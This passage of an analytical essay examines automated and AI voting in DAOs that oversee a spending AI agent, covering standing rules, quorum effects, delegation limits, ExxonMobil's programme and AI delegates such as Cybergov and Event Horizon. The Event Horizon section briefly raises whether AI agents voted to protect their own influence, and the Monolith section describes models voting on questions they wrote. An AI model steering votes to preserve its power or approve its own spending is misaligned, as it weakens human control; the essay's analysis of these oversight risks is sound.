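A standing rule suits decisions that are too large for the agent to make alone but too small to need thousands of people's attention, such as a $2,000 payment to a supplier the agent has used for a year. The software checks a few facts about the payment against the holder's conditions, and the same facts always lead to the same vote.

### One automatic vote, step by step

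Suppose the agent proposes to pay a data supplier $1,500, and a holder with 100 tokens has switched on a rule. The software first translates the proposal's executable code into a recipient and an amount. It decides on those facts alone, because a fixed program can't interpret the written description. If the code does anything except transfer money from the treasury, the software refers the proposal to the holder, because a call to an unfamiliar contract could have effects that a simple rule would miss.

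Next, the software checks the proposal's risk class. If the organisation publishes its criteria, the software can work out the class itself and catch a proposer who chose the wrong one. It then checks the proposal against the holder's own conditions, which may be stricter than the organisation's, and either chooses a vote or refers the proposal. Either way, it records the facts it used and the condition that decided the result, and it tells the holder, who can still step in before voting closes.

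In pseudocode, the rule could look like this:

```
when a proposal opens for voting:
    payment = decode(proposal.actions)

    if payment is not a single transfer from the treasury:   refer
    else if risk_class(payment) is not LOW:                  refer
    else if payment.recipient is on my blocked list:         choose AGAINST
    else if payment.amount <= $2,000
        and first payment to recipient was >= 365 days ago
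        and weekly_total + payment.amount <= $5,000:         choose FOR
    else:                                                    refer

    record the facts, the line that matched and the choice
    tell the holder

24 hours before voting closes:
    if the holder has voted or withdrawn permission:   stop
    else if the rule chose a vote:                     cast it
    else:                                              apply the default
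```

The weekly total has to include payments that are still open for voting. If the agent files three $2,000 proposals on the same morning in a week with no other payments, a rule that counts only completed payments calculates a total of zero each time and approves all three, although together they exceed the $5,000 limit.

The rule waits until the last day because some voting systems don't let holders change their votes. Snapshot lets a holder replace a vote while voting is open, but OpenZeppelin's standard contracts accept only one final vote per account. Waiting gives the holder six days to intervene. But many automatic votes can then arrive too late for opponents to respond, so it would help if the software published its intended votes early. Under Lido's two-phase system, the software would have to cast approvals within the first three days, since nobody can add support after that.

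### When no condition matches

People install this software because they don't want to read proposals, so many of them will ignore the ones it refers back to them. The result then depends on the software's default, which could be to leave the vote uncast, abstain, approve or reject.

Suppose 2,000 small holders use the same rule, and the largest holder proposes paying $60,000 to a new contractor. The rule refers the proposal to the 2,000 holders, and none of them reply. The largest holder votes in favour, 100 other small holders vote against, and nobody else takes part.

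| Default | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave uncast | 120,000 | 10,000 | 0 | Fails for lack of a quorum |
| Abstain | 120,000 | 10,000 | 200,000 | Passes |
| Approve | 320,000 | 10,000 | 0 | Passes |
| Reject | 120,000 | 210,000 | 0 | Fails |

A rule that abstains by default lets the largest holder decide, because abstentions count towards the quorum here. A rule that approves by default is worse, because it supports every proposal the holder failed to foresee, and an attacker would look for such proposals.

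Rejecting by default is safer for spending proposals, but it could leave the organisation unable to act. With 200,000 automatic votes against, supporters of any unusual proposal would need the votes of the largest holder and at least three of the next nine, or of small holders with an equivalent number of votes. Rejection is also the wrong default for a proposal to switch the agent off.

Leaving the vote uncast changes the result least and is probably the best general choice, although some useful proposals will then miss the quorum. Realms, a service for DAOs on the Solana blockchain, gives developers sample code for a voting agent that votes only if it concludes from its analysis that it should. The sample doesn't tell the owner which proposals the agent skipped, so a developer would have to add that.

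### Limiting what the software can do

In the Realms guide, a token owner assigns voting power to a separate blockchain account that the agent controls. That account holds only enough money for transaction fees, so someone who stole the agent's key could vote but couldn't sell the owner's tokens. Realms also advises developers to log the agent's reasons and limit how often it acts, and says owners can revoke the assignment at any time.

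The instruction that assigns the votes has no field for an expiry date, a maximum number of votes or a type of proposal. Any such limits would have to be in the agent's own software, where a bug could disable them and someone who stole the key could ignore them.

Regent, a prototype built for a hackathon in 2026, enforces several limits on the blockchain instead. According to HackQuest's *Regent*, the holder signs one permission that allows the agent only to cast votes in a single DAO, and sets an expiry date and a maximum number of votes. A coordinating agent can pass the permission to a second agent that analyses proposals, but only in a narrower form, and contracts check this when the second agent votes. The holder can cancel the permission for every agent in the delegation chain with one instruction, and the next attempt to vote then fails.

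Regent's developers cast a real vote this way on Base, a network that runs on top of Ethereum. Regent uses a language model to make each decision, but the same permission would work for a fixed rule. Regent is a hackathon project, so it is evidence that the mechanism can work, but so far it reveals little about mistakes or attacks in everyday use.

An agent with permission only to vote can still vote to empty the treasury. Limiting the number of votes doesn't help much, because a vote on a $100 payment counts the same as a vote to change the spending limits. The voting agent would need about 900 votes a month to cover all of the example agent's payments, and an attacker might need only one. A stronger design would have a contract inspect each proposal before accepting the vote. The holder could then allow only votes for transfers of up to $2,000, and a compromised voting agent couldn't change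 that limit.

Organisations where fixed rules already vote for people are hard to find. Ballandies and colleagues name UOMI, a blockchain for AI agents, as a place where agents vote for token holders under rules stored on the blockchain, but they cite no source. *UOMI* (2024), a promotional article from before the network's launch, advertised agents capable of "even governing decentralized organizations". In July 2026 a company profile by Parse (2026) still listed voting among the agents' abilities. None of these accounts identifies a vote that an agent cast, a DAO where it happened or a rule that it followed. Without such a record, UOMI's automatic voting remains an advertised feature and can't show how standing rules perform.

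### What revocation cannot undo

Revoking permission doesn't bring back money that a vote has already released, and it may not stop the software from voting on open proposals. OpenZeppelin's contracts fix voting power when voting begins, so an agent named as a holder's delegate keeps the holder's votes on every open proposal, even after the holder withdraws the delegation. In the example organisation, that could be 210 proposals. The holder couldn't vote on those proposals, because the contract recorded the votes under the agent's account.

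Regent avoids this problem because the agent votes through the holder's own account, so revocation takes effect at the next attempted vote. Votes the agent has already cast stand unless the voting system allows changes. A holder who checks the record once a month would find about 900 votes, most on proposals that had already closed.

Providers may also be able to stop the software. Event Horizon, which votes in the DAO that governs the Arbitrum network, sends all its members' votes through AI agents. Members can tell their agent how to vote, but the agent casts the vote, and Event Horizon can block that vote. This lets the provider deal with a faulty or abusive agent without waiting for its owner to notice. It also lets the provider block a legitimate vote, so holders should be able to remove the agent and vote for themselves without the provider's help.

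### Meeting the quorum without any readers

If 2,000 small holders in the example organisation adopt one provider's rule, they contribute 200,000 votes to every payment that satisfies it. That meets the quorum of 150,000 even if nobody has read the proposal. The quorum is supposed to stop a few people from deciding something without everyone else knowing, but once enough holders use the software, it no longer does this for payments that fit the rule. Whoever writes the rule gains influence over all of those payments.

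Opponents would need at least 200,000 votes to stop such a payment, and the largest holder and two of the nine next largest have only 180,000 between them. Under the objection window described earlier, 5,000 tokens would be enough. In both systems a payment goes ahead unless people object, but under automatic approval it takes 40 times as many tokens to stop one. If an organisation wants routine payments to pass by default, an objection window would do this more openly and protect the minority better.

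An organisation could instead count automatic votes towards the majority but not the quorum. Each payment would then need 150,000 votes that people had cast individually, which defeats the purpose of automating a $1,500 payment. This rule makes more sense for decisions above the low-risk class, such as a new contract or a change in the agent's limits. A holder's software could still vote on those, but the quorum would have to come from votes people cast themselves.

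Automatic votes can be hard to identify. A permission like Regent's leaves a record on the blockchain, but a holder can also give a program the key to their main account, and its votes would look the same as votes cast by hand. If automatic votes counted for less, holders would have a reason to hide them. It may be more practical to give all votes full weight and publish separate totals for known automatic votes and the rest. Members would at least learn, for example, that a payment had passed with 200,000 automatic votes and 3,000 others, even if some of the 3,000 came from undeclared software or people who hadn't read the proposal.

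### Fund managers and proxy advisers

Company shareholders have used automatic voting for much longer. Large fund managers may have to vote at thousands of annual meetings, so many pay proxy advisers, mainly Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, to study the proposals and recommend votes. Some managers automatically vote as their adviser recommends, which critics call robo-voting.

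Iliev and Lowry (2015), in *Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?*, compared the published votes of American mutual funds with ISS's recommendations. More than a quarter of the funds relied almost entirely on ISS. Funds that stood to gain more from studying a vote were less likely to follow ISS, which fits the idea that holders let someone else decide when their stake is too small to justify the work. In *The Realities of Robo-Voting* (2018), Doyle identified 175 investment managers, together managing more than $5 trillion, whose votes matched ISS's recommendations at least 95 per cent of the time. That figure probably overstates automatic voting, because many ballot items are uncontroversial and a manager who read every one could still nearly always agree with ISS. Doyle's publisher, the American Council for Capital Formation, is also a business group that campaigned against the advisers' influence.

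A better way to measure the advisers' influence is to compare similar companies that received different advice, as *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Shen, 2016) does. In 2010 and 2011, ISS looked more closely at executive pay when a company's returns to shareholders fell below a cutoff. Companies just below the cutoff resembled those just above it, but were more likely to get a negative recommendation. From this comparison, Malenko and Shen estimated that a negative recommendation reduced support for a company's pay plan by about 25 percentage points. This is good evidence that advice changes votes, but it doesn't show how many of those votes were automatic, since some managers may have read ISS's analysis and found it convincing.

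### How bought advice can displace research

Following an adviser can do harm even if the adviser knows more than the people who follow it. Malenko and Malenko (2019) explain why in *Proxy Advisory Firms*. In their model, shareholders vote on a proposal that may raise or lower the value of their company. Each can pay to research it, buy a recommendation from a single adviser, do both or do neither. The adviser sets its price to maximise its profit. Shareholders who do their own research form independent opinions, so one's mistake may cancel out another's, but those who follow the recommendation all make the same mistake when it is wrong.

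An example much simpler than the model shows the effect. Suppose five holders have equal votes, and each is right 70 per cent of the time after doing their own research. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. An adviser who is right 75 per cent of the time sells recommendations for less than the research costs. Any one holder who buys them is better informed and saves money. But once three holders follow the adviser, the adviser decides every vote and the group is right only 75 per cent of the time. The other two can no longer change the result, so they have no reason to keep doing research.

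A holder who researches a vote does all the work but receives only part of the benefit, and only when their vote decides the result. That makes the adviser's recommendation an attractive shortcut, even when the group would do better without it. In the full model, the adviser improves decisions only if its information is accurate enough to make up for the research that holders stop doing.

Whether a standing rule does similar damage depends on how much research it displaces. A small holder with one cent at stake in a payment wasn't going to investigate it, so a rule that catches even a few bad payments may be an improvement. Larger holders are more of a concern, because one with $360 a day at stake might have paid someone to read the proposals and could stop once 2,000 automatic votes had made the result almost certain.

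### ExxonMobil's standing instruction

ExxonMobil, the oil company, has extended automatic voting to individuals who own its shares. The company wrote in *Your shares, your say* (2025) that individuals held nearly 40 per cent of its shares and that about three-quarters of those individuals didn't vote. Willkie's *Shifting from Manual to Automatic* (2025) points out that low turnout among individuals gives institutions and activist investors more influence.

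The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, asked for views on standing voting instructions in 2010, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Skadden Discusses SEC Grant of No-Action Relief for Retail Voting Program*. Under SEC rules, permission to vote someone else's shares normally covers only one annual meeting. ExxonMobil argued that a standing instruction could comply because shareholders would remain free to override it at each meeting. On 15 September 2025 the SEC's staff agreed not to recommend enforcement action against ExxonMobil's programme.

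Gibson Dunn's *SEC Staff Permits Groundbreaking Retail Shareholder Voting Program* (2025) sets out the terms. Shareholders can have their shares follow the board's recommendations on everything, or on everything except contested board elections and major deals such as mergers. Enrolment is free and continues until they leave. They still receive the usual documents and reminders that they have enrolled, and they can override any automatic vote by voting in the ordinary way. The company casts the automatic votes on the day it publishes its proxy statement, which explains what is on the ballot, so almost nobody will have read it by then.

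By 1 March 2026, more than 100,000 shareholders had enrolled in ExxonMobil's programme, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Pension Asks Exxon to Alter ‘Self-Interested’ Voting Program* (2026). ExxonMobil put their combined holding at 150 million shares, which is between 3 and 4 per cent of the company and roughly 9 per cent of the shares that individuals own. The company presented this as enthusiasm for the programme. The programme may also have increased participation, but the enrolment figures don't show how many of these shareholders already voted.

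The main objection was that shareholders could only choose to support the board. New York City's comptroller, acting for a police pension fund, proposed adding other options, such as customised policies or a general vote against management. The text in PRI's *Board-Aligned Automatic Voting at Exxon Mobil Corporation* also accuses the company of inconsistency, because in 2019 it had asked the SEC to ban automatic votes cast soon after a proxy adviser's recommendation.

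ExxonMobil replied that the 2019 letter was about institutions handing over votes they cast for other people, whereas individuals in its programme were deciding how to vote their own shares. It also argued that its directors couldn't legally ask shareholders to vote against the directors' own recommendations. That may be a good reason for someone other than the company to run a neutral service. ExxonMobil said that others were free to set up their own programmes.

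The company also rejected an abstain option, arguing that shareholders could abstain by not enrolling and not voting. But abstaining and not voting can affect the quorum differently, as the example of the $60,000 contract showed. According to Gibson Dunn, one advantage of standing instructions for companies is that they help reach a quorum.

Other critics thought the programme broke the law. As You Sow's *Shareholders Ask SEC to Reconsider ExxonMobil Program Locking in Pro-Management Vote* (2025) announced a request that the SEC withdraw its approval. According to ExxonMobil, As You Sow, which represents shareholders, has its own automatic voting service, so it objects to this programme's design rather than to automatic voting in general. Bloomberg Law's *Exxon Mobil Shareholder Sues Board Over Automatic Voting Program* (2025) reported that a pension fund sued the board in October 2025, accusing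 it of trying to "weaponize retail shareholder apathy". A second pension fund sued in December, seeking damages and an order against the programme. Its lawyers' page, BFA's *Boca Raton Police and Fire Fighters’ Retirement System v. Exxon Mobil Corp*, lists the case as pending.

Seward & Kissel's *The Next Move in Retail Shareholder Voting* raises the more general worry that people who enrol may stop following the company and not learn what is on the ballot. The right to override an automatic vote is of little use to someone who doesn't know the vote is happening. Christina Sautter, a law professor, objected that shareholders would hand over their votes "blindly and in perpetuity, sight unseen". ExxonMobil's *Comment on New York City Comptroller’s Politically Motivated Attempt to Mislead Shareholders* (2026) called such statements false and accused Sautter of failing to research the programme's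 design.

Shareholders voted on the comptroller's proposal in May 2026. Under the programme's terms, enrolled shares counted against the proposal unless their owners intervened, so the programme added default votes against a challenge to itself. Those votes didn't decide the result. ExxonMobil's *Summary of 2026 Proxy Voting Results* (2026) reports that the proposal received 23.5 per cent, at a meeting where 3.6 billion shares were represented. Enrolled shares made up only about 4 per cent of the shares represented.

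### AI in company voting, and the limits of the comparison

Some investors are now replacing proxy advisers with AI. In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan's asset-management business was dropping outside advisers for its American votes and would instead use Proxy IQ, an in-house AI system, to analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. This could restore some of the independent research that is lost when investors rely on the same advisers. But if many managers build on the same few language models, they may again make the same mistakes.

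Token holders have less protection than shareholders when an automatic vote goes wrong. ExxonMobil's directors have a legal duty to its shareholders, so shareholders who instruct their votes to follow the board are relying on people a court can hold to account. An AI agent has no such duty, and a standing rule that approved whatever the agent proposed would remove the check the vote was meant to provide. Companies must also follow disclosure rules and give shareholders weeks of notice before an annual meeting, while the example agent files 30 proposals a day.

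Votes in a DAO can also take effect sooner. The comptroller's proposal was a request, so ExxonMobil's board would still have had to act on it, whereas a smart contract can pay out as soon as a vote and any delay are over. Shareholders who think a programme is unlawful can ask a regulator or a court to stop it, but in a DAO the money may be gone before anyone has identified whom to sue.

Automatic votes would also matter much more in a DAO with low turnout than they do at ExxonMobil. Institutions already vote most of ExxonMobil's shares, and 87.8 per cent of all shares were represented at its 2026 meeting. If holders of only 6 per cent of a DAO's tokens normally voted, and holders of another 3.7 per cent enrolled in a similar programme, automatic votes would make up about 38 per cent of the votes cast.

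## Delegating votes to people and to language models

A standing rule can approve a $1,500 payment to a familiar supplier, but it sends anything unusual back to a token holder who may not answer. A delegate can read and judge those proposals, and the holder can switch delegates at any time. Most delegates are people or companies, but since 2025 a few have been language models. In either case, the holder has to trust the delegate to study each proposal and vote as the holder would want.

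### Human delegates and their pay

Delegation spares token holders the work of constant review and lets specialists follow the proposals and publish reasons for their votes. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) adds that it creates a layer of representatives who may differ greatly from the token holders they represent. A DAO can have thousands of registered delegates while a few hold most of the delegated votes. Published reasons, disclosed conflicts of interest and a simple way to switch delegates make it easier to challenge a representative, but they don't prevent votes from becoming concentrated among a few delegates.

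Suppose 3,000 small holders in the example organisation delegate to the same person, who owns no tokens. That delegate has 300,000 votes, two and a half times as many as the largest holder, but loses nothing if the agent wastes the treasury, so the argument that people with the most at stake should decide doesn't apply to them. They also have little reason to spend the 75 hours a month it would take to read the agent's 900 payment proposals.

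Some organisations therefore pay their delegates. A scheme in the Arbitrum DAO, listed on Goverland, budgeted $15,000 for votes held between November 2025 and January 2026 that needed the DAO's higher, "constitutional" quorum. It capped payouts at $700 and required delegates to have at least 200,000 votes. Votes against a proposal don't normally count towards Arbitrum's quorum, but the scheme counted them towards rewards so that delegates could oppose a proposal without risking their pay. This removed one reason to vote dishonestly, but the scheme still paid delegates whether or not they had read the proposal.

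### Why pay cannot always reward an honest vote

An organisation would like to pay delegates to study a proposal and vote based on what they find. Beccuti and Schneider (2026), in *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance*, show why this is hard. Both work at the Cardano Foundation, which supports a blockchain whose token holders delegate their votes to representatives.

In the model, an odd number of delegates vote on a proposal that is either good or bad. They all start with the same estimate of the chance that it is good. Each delegate then chooses how much effort *x* to put into research, between 0 and ½, at a cost of *a* × *x*. The research gives the right answer with probability ½ + *x*, so a delegate who makes no effort is right half the time and one who makes the maximum effort is always right. Effort also attracts delegated votes, so each delegate's share of the voting power equals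 their share of the total effort. The delegates care only about their pay and the cost of their effort. A vote is sincere if it is for the answer the delegate thinks more likely after doing the research.

The organisation can't observe whether the proposal was good, so it can base payments only on which delegates voted with the winning side and how much effort each one made, which it can infer from their voting power. Beccuti and Schneider prove that, unless the starting estimate is exactly 50 per cent, no payment rule of this kind makes a sincere vote earn more than an insincere one at every combination of effort levels.

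The proof needs only one case. Suppose everyone starts out 70 per cent confident that the proposal is good. All the delegates except one do a little research, which is right 60 per cent of the time. They vote yes whatever they find, because even a delegate who finds evidence against the proposal still thinks it is 61 per cent likely to be good. The remaining delegate does research that is right 80 per cent of the time. Favourable evidence raises this delegate's confidence to 90 per cent, and unfavourable evidence lowers it to 37 per cent, so the sincere vote is yes in the first case and no in the second.

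Since the others vote yes regardless, the well-informed delegate's expected pay depends only on their own vote. It is *Y* if they vote yes and *N* if they vote no. For sincere voting to pay strictly more, *Y* must be greater than *N* after favourable evidence, and *N* must be greater than *Y* after unfavourable evidence. No single payment rule can meet both conditions. At best, a rule can pay the same for either vote, which leaves the delegate with no financial reason to prefer a sincere vote to an insincere one, or the reverse.

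The theorem does not rule out good incentives at the effort levels that delegates actually choose, and it does not cover delegates who own tokens or want to protect a reputation. But its awkward case, a single well-informed dissenter among people who follow the general view, matters because an organisation needs that kind of delegate.

A second result is that when the budget is fixed, adding delegates reduces each one's pay, so each does less research. With a budget of 1.2, an effort cost of *a* = 1 and a starting estimate of 50 per cent, three delegates who share the budget in proportion to their effort are right as a group 86.2 per cent of the time. For 121 delegates making equal effort, Beccuti and Schneider's formula puts the limit at about 59 per cent. The result doesn't apply if the organisation concentrates its budget on a few delegates, which would improve the research but leave fewer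 people in charge.

Beccuti and Schneider also examine a rule that pays only the winning side, and only if that side includes a majority of the delegates, regardless of how many votes each holds. This condition stops a delegate with 60 per cent of the votes from winning alone and collecting the whole budget. When all delegates make the same effort, this rule does make sincere voting strictly best. With three delegates and the same budget, it can raise the group's accuracy from 86.2 to 91.2 per cent.

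That improvement may not happen, because the delegates do more work for the same pay. After subtracting the cost of effort, each keeps 0.083 instead of 0.133, so they would all prefer the lower effort, which the rule also allows. They could also agree to vote yes on everything, and nobody would gain by breaking the agreement because a lone dissenter is never paid. Visible running totals would make this worse by letting delegates wait and copy one another. The paper outlines a version for Cardano that would keep votes secret until the deadline.

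Language models make research much cheaper, but the company that runs a model has a similar incentive. If it earns a fee for each holder who signs up, it can increase its profit by switching to a cheaper model that writes equally fluent reasons for its votes.

### Agents that learn one holder's views

In February 2026 Buterin proposed giving each holder a personal voting agent that would learn the holder's preferences from past behaviour and cast routine votes. When an issue was important and the agent was unsure how the holder would vote, it would ask them. NEAR, another blockchain project, plans similar "digital twins", AI delegates that each vote as one member would.

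If an agent of this kind asked its owner about 2 per cent of the example organisation's payments, the owner would get 18 questions a month. At five minutes each, they would take an hour and a half, instead of the 75 hours needed for all the payments. Being able to choose which payments to ask about is the agent's main advantage over a standing rule, which can't distinguish an important exception from a trivial one.

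The arrangement relies on the agent detecting when its prediction of the owner's views is uncertain. If it assigns high confidence to a wrong prediction, it will vote without consulting the owner, who may not discover the error until the money is gone. It is also difficult to define which votes are important enough to refer to the owner. A $60,000 contract puts only $6 at stake for someone with 100 tokens, so an agent that considered only its owner's possible loss would rarely consult them. The agent would have to assess how much each proposal matters to the organisation, including proposals that spend nothing, such as one to raise the governed agent's spending limit.

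The developers of a rival voting system object to letting AI vote for people at all. In BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, they agree with Buterin that turnout is low, large holders have too much power, and social pressure makes people hide their views. But they would give the vote back to the human and use cryptography to keep it secret.

A secret ballot would help holders who are afraid to oppose a founder in public, and would make it harder to copy the author of a proposal. But holders would still have 30 proposals a day to read. The objection is strongest for the few decisions that determine what an organisation is for, since people could reasonably find time for those.

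### Cybergov

Some other AI delegates do not try to represent anyone in particular. Cybergov, for example, voted by its own published instructions in the governance of Polkadot, a network of linked blockchains where token holders vote on treasury spending and other matters. Its developer applied for a delegation from the Web3 Foundation, which supports Polkadot, under the Decentralized Voices programme.

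Karim's application in *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5* describes Cybergov, which gives three language models the same information but different instructions. One is told to prioritise Polkadot's growth and market position, another the health of the treasury and developer activity, and the third security and decentralisation. Cybergov votes for or against a proposal only if at least two models agree, and otherwise abstains. Karim warned that the models would sometimes invent facts, and had not yet decided what to do about proposals written to manipulate them.

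*Cybergov V0*, Karim's account of the finished system, explains how each vote happens:

1. A program checks for new proposals every hour and collects their text.
2. A separate language model prepares the material by answering simple questions about the proposal.
3. The three models run on public computers belonging to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and each gives a vote and its reasons.
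4. The software computes a hash of the inputs and outputs. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file it came from.
5. An account with permission to vote submits the decision and the hash to the blockchain, and another program posts the reasons on the proposal's page.

Cybergov abstains if a proposal depends heavily on linked documents, because their authors could change them after the vote. Anyone who thinks the models made a mistake can publicly ask for a new vote.

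The public runs guard against an operator who quietly decides the vote and attributes it to the AI. Karim admits that the operator could forge the inputs, but argues that other people could detect this. The runs are numbered consecutively, so observers could also notice if someone reran the models until they gave a convenient answer. The records can't show that the vote was wise. All three models also rely on the same prepared material, so an error in step 2 could distort all their answers.

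According to *DV Rebooted* (yay.oi, 2025), the AI agents Cybergov and GoverNoun AI each received voting power of 200,000 DOT and 5,000 KSM, the tokens of Polkadot and its sister network, Kusama. The seven human-run organisations in the programme received 2 million DOT and 30,000 KSM, and had to vote on at least half of all proposals, while the AI agents had no minimum.

There appears to be no published total of Cybergov's votes. In one vote archived by Polkassembly, all three models abstained, and the record includes a notice that they can make mistakes or miss nuance. In a trial on a test network, the models unanimously rejected Karim's proposal to build a forest on the moon. Someone could compile a total from the individual records, but it would show only what Cybergov decided, and a person would still have to judge which funded projects were worth the money.

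Cybergov's delegation ended with the programme. Blockchain.News' *Web3 Foundation Ends Decentralized Voices After Cohort 5* (2025) reported in December that there would be no further round for the time being, and Subsquare's *Decentralized Voices* gives 15 January 2026 as the closing date. Human delegates in that round also lost their delegations, so this is not evidence that the Web3 Foundation thought Cybergov had failed.

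### The jury argument

Karim's case for using three models is that several judges who are each right more often than not will do better by majority vote than any one of them alone. Suppose each is right 60 per cent of the time and they make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

- All three right: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216
- Exactly two right: 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432

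The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time. Adding more judges would raise this figure, but if each judge were wrong more often than right, a larger jury would do worse.

| Judges | Majority is right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |

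If three language models are each right 60 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote among them gets about five more decisions in 100 right than one model would. But language models often make the same mistakes, and if the three always did, their vote would be no more accurate than one model's. Karim assumed that each model would be right more than half the time but did not measure this.

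Cybergov's design also fits the argument poorly. The calculation assumes that all the judges are answering the same question and that it has a right answer. Cybergov's models have different priorities, so one might correctly conclude that a marketing campaign would help Polkadot grow while another correctly concluded that the treasury couldn't afford it. Neither would be mistaken, so outvoting one of them wouldn't correct an error. A two-to-one vote is a compromise among three goals. That may be a sensible way to spend money, but the 64.8 per cent figure doesn't apply to it.

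### Event Horizon

Event Horizon began as an attempt to get more people to vote. In September 2024 the Arbitrum DAO lent it the voting power of 7 million ARB, the DAO's governance token, for one year. The DAO's signers kept custody of the tokens. Members of a public pool would decide together how to cast the votes, which would give people with few tokens a reason to take part.

Event Horizon reported that only 10 to 15 people had voted on a typical proposal in the first six months, although it had expected a few thousand. Since the pool voted as a block, eight people could sometimes direct 7 million votes. After talking to its users, Event Horizon concluded that they cared about the decisions but didn't have time to read the forums and proposals.

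Event Horizon then offered participants AI agents. After a user spent less than two minutes answering a few questions, the agent voted from then on. It based its votes on the proposal and the forum discussion, and the user could see its intended vote and intervene. Within two weeks the pool had about 150 agents. Event Horizon calculated that each participant now represented about 43,000 ARB, worth some $21,500 at the price it used. Getting this much influence for so little effort attracted abuse. According to the update, someone had recently used multiple accounts. Event Horizon tightened its checks and offered to abstain whenever the pool was likely to decide a contentious vote.

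In May 2025 L2BEAT, one of the DAO's delegates, challenged the arrangement in its *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*. L2BEAT had supported the original experiment but said that it had not delivered what it promised, and that the DAO had never approved the change to AI agents. Event Horizon was by then the 19th-largest delegate, almost entirely because of the loan. L2BEAT put three options to a vote: leave the 7 million ARB in place, cut it to 100,000, or end the experiment.

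Many delegates liked the idea of AI agents but thought 7 million votes was too many for a project they had not approved. Some wanted to end the loan, arguing that other projects would otherwise feel free to change their purpose without asking. The main argument for keeping the loan was that Arbitrum was struggling to reach its quorum, and one delegate feared losing the 7 million votes that Event Horizon reliably cast. Others wanted to cut the loan to 500,000 or 1 million votes, but L2BEAT had not put those figures on the ballot.

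Voters chose to cut the loan to 100,000 ARB. More than 3 per cent of the eligible tokens were used to vote, according to an update in the thread for the *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power*, and the signers started returning 6.9 million ARB to the treasury. In Event Horizon's own pool, there were 189 votes for the cut, 25 for leaving the loan unchanged, 3 for ending it and 1 abstention. The agents had read the forum, where Event Horizon and many delegates had endorsed the cut, so they may just have followed the prevailing opinion rather than shown that they were not trying to protect their own influence.

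In the *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power* discussion, a delegate called SEEDGov questioned who controlled Event Horizon's agents. Event Horizon had 187 active agents, but only 18 people had voted in its pool the previous December. Another participant argued that replacing people with AI went against the purpose of DAOs.

Event Horizon's pool kept voting after the cut. A Goverland record of an Arbitrum council election shows 385 votes cast in the pool by early December 2025. Meanwhile, in its *Agentic Governance Initiative*, Event Horizon invited delegates to help draft a new plan for AI voting in the DAO. Shreves, in *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, writes that many early AI governance projects have shut down, stalled or lost their funding. Event Horizon lost most of its votes because it had changed its purpose without permission, so its case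 doesn't show whether the agents voted well.

### Monolith and an empty ballot box

Monolith, a system hosted by the MIT Media Lab, is an example of AI delegates voting with almost no human participation. It does not use tokens. Language models write and answer hypothetical questions, such as how to share groundwater during a drought, and people may vote too. MIT Media Lab's *Decision Round Dashboard* lists 16 decided rounds and one human participant in total.

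When no human votes, Monolith adopts the models' answer. In the groundwater round, GPT 5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered eight times, and all 16 answers favoured strict limits on extraction. MIT Media Lab attributes 100 per cent of the result to machines. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the two voters, had also written the question and its six options. In another round recorded by MIT Media Lab, GPT 5.6 Luna preferred option E in six of its eight answers, while Claude Sonnet 5 preferred option A in six of its eight. Option A won, again without a human vote.

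This is harmless in a demonstration. In an organisation that governed an AI agent, the same rule would let models approve the agent's spending whenever the human members stopped voting, and the published result would look like any other decision. Requiring a quorum of human votes would prevent this, if the organisation could tell human votes from automatic ones.

### How often an AI voter matches the result

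None of these projects measured how good its votes were. *DAO-AI*, by researchers at Columbia University and IBM, is a more systematic test in which a language model, GPT-4o mini, chose an option on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap, Lido and Arbitrum. The software collected each proposal's text, the forum discussion, the pattern of votes and market data, and prompted the model to choose the option that would most help the organisation's long-term growth.

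The model's choice matched the final result 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 76.6 per cent for human voters who had taken part at least five times. The researchers conclude that the model could stand in for an average voter. But most of the proposals were easy to predict, since the winning option had 94 per cent of the voting power on average. The model matched the result only 54.2 per cent of the time on 156 contested proposals, where the winner had no more than 60 per cent and a delegate's vote was most likely to matter.

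The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. A person who votes against a proposal that passes may have good reasons and isn't trying to predict the result. On another measure in the paper, average agreement was almost equal, at 91.2 per cent for the model and 90.8 per cent for people.

The researchers don't report an obvious test, which would be to compare the model with a program that approves everything, but their breakdown of the results allows a rough estimate.

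| Type of proposal | Number | Model matched result | People matched result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, change | 2,553 | 99.1% | 94.3% |
| Two options, no change | 398 | 63.7% | 61.2% |
| Several options, change | 360 | 89.1% | 83.3% |
| Several options, no change | 71 | 35.7% | 42.1% |

The paper doesn't make clear what "change" means. The table's title suggests the decision that voters reached, but a note under the table refers to what the proposal asked for. If "change" means that voters approved a change, a program that always said yes would match 2,553 of the 2,951 two-option results, or 86.5 per cent. The model scored 94.3 per cent on the same proposals, so it would be better than automatic approval, but by much less than the 92.5 per cent figure seems to suggest. The model would also have supported about 144 of the 398 proposals that voters turned down. If "change" describes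 only what the proposal asked for, the score for always approving can't be calculated from the table, and it might be closer to the model's.

### Did the model see the answer?

The model might have scored well because its data revealed the result. The data included the running vote total, which usually shows who will win when the deadline is near. The market data covered three days on either side of the voting period, so some of it may date from after the result.

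The researchers tested the effect of late information in part by running the model again as if voting had just begun, with only the proposal, its author's reputation and similar past cases. It matched the result 91.7 per cent of the time, compared with 92.5 per cent when it had the later information. The later information changed the model's choice on 134 proposals, for a net gain of about 26 matches. Late information therefore explains very little of the overall score.

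It might explain more of the score on close votes, but the paper doesn't give the early results for the contested proposals separately. The early run also wouldn't help if the model's training data included the outcomes of older proposals. Testing the model on proposals written after its training ended would avoid that problem.

### Matching the result is not voting well

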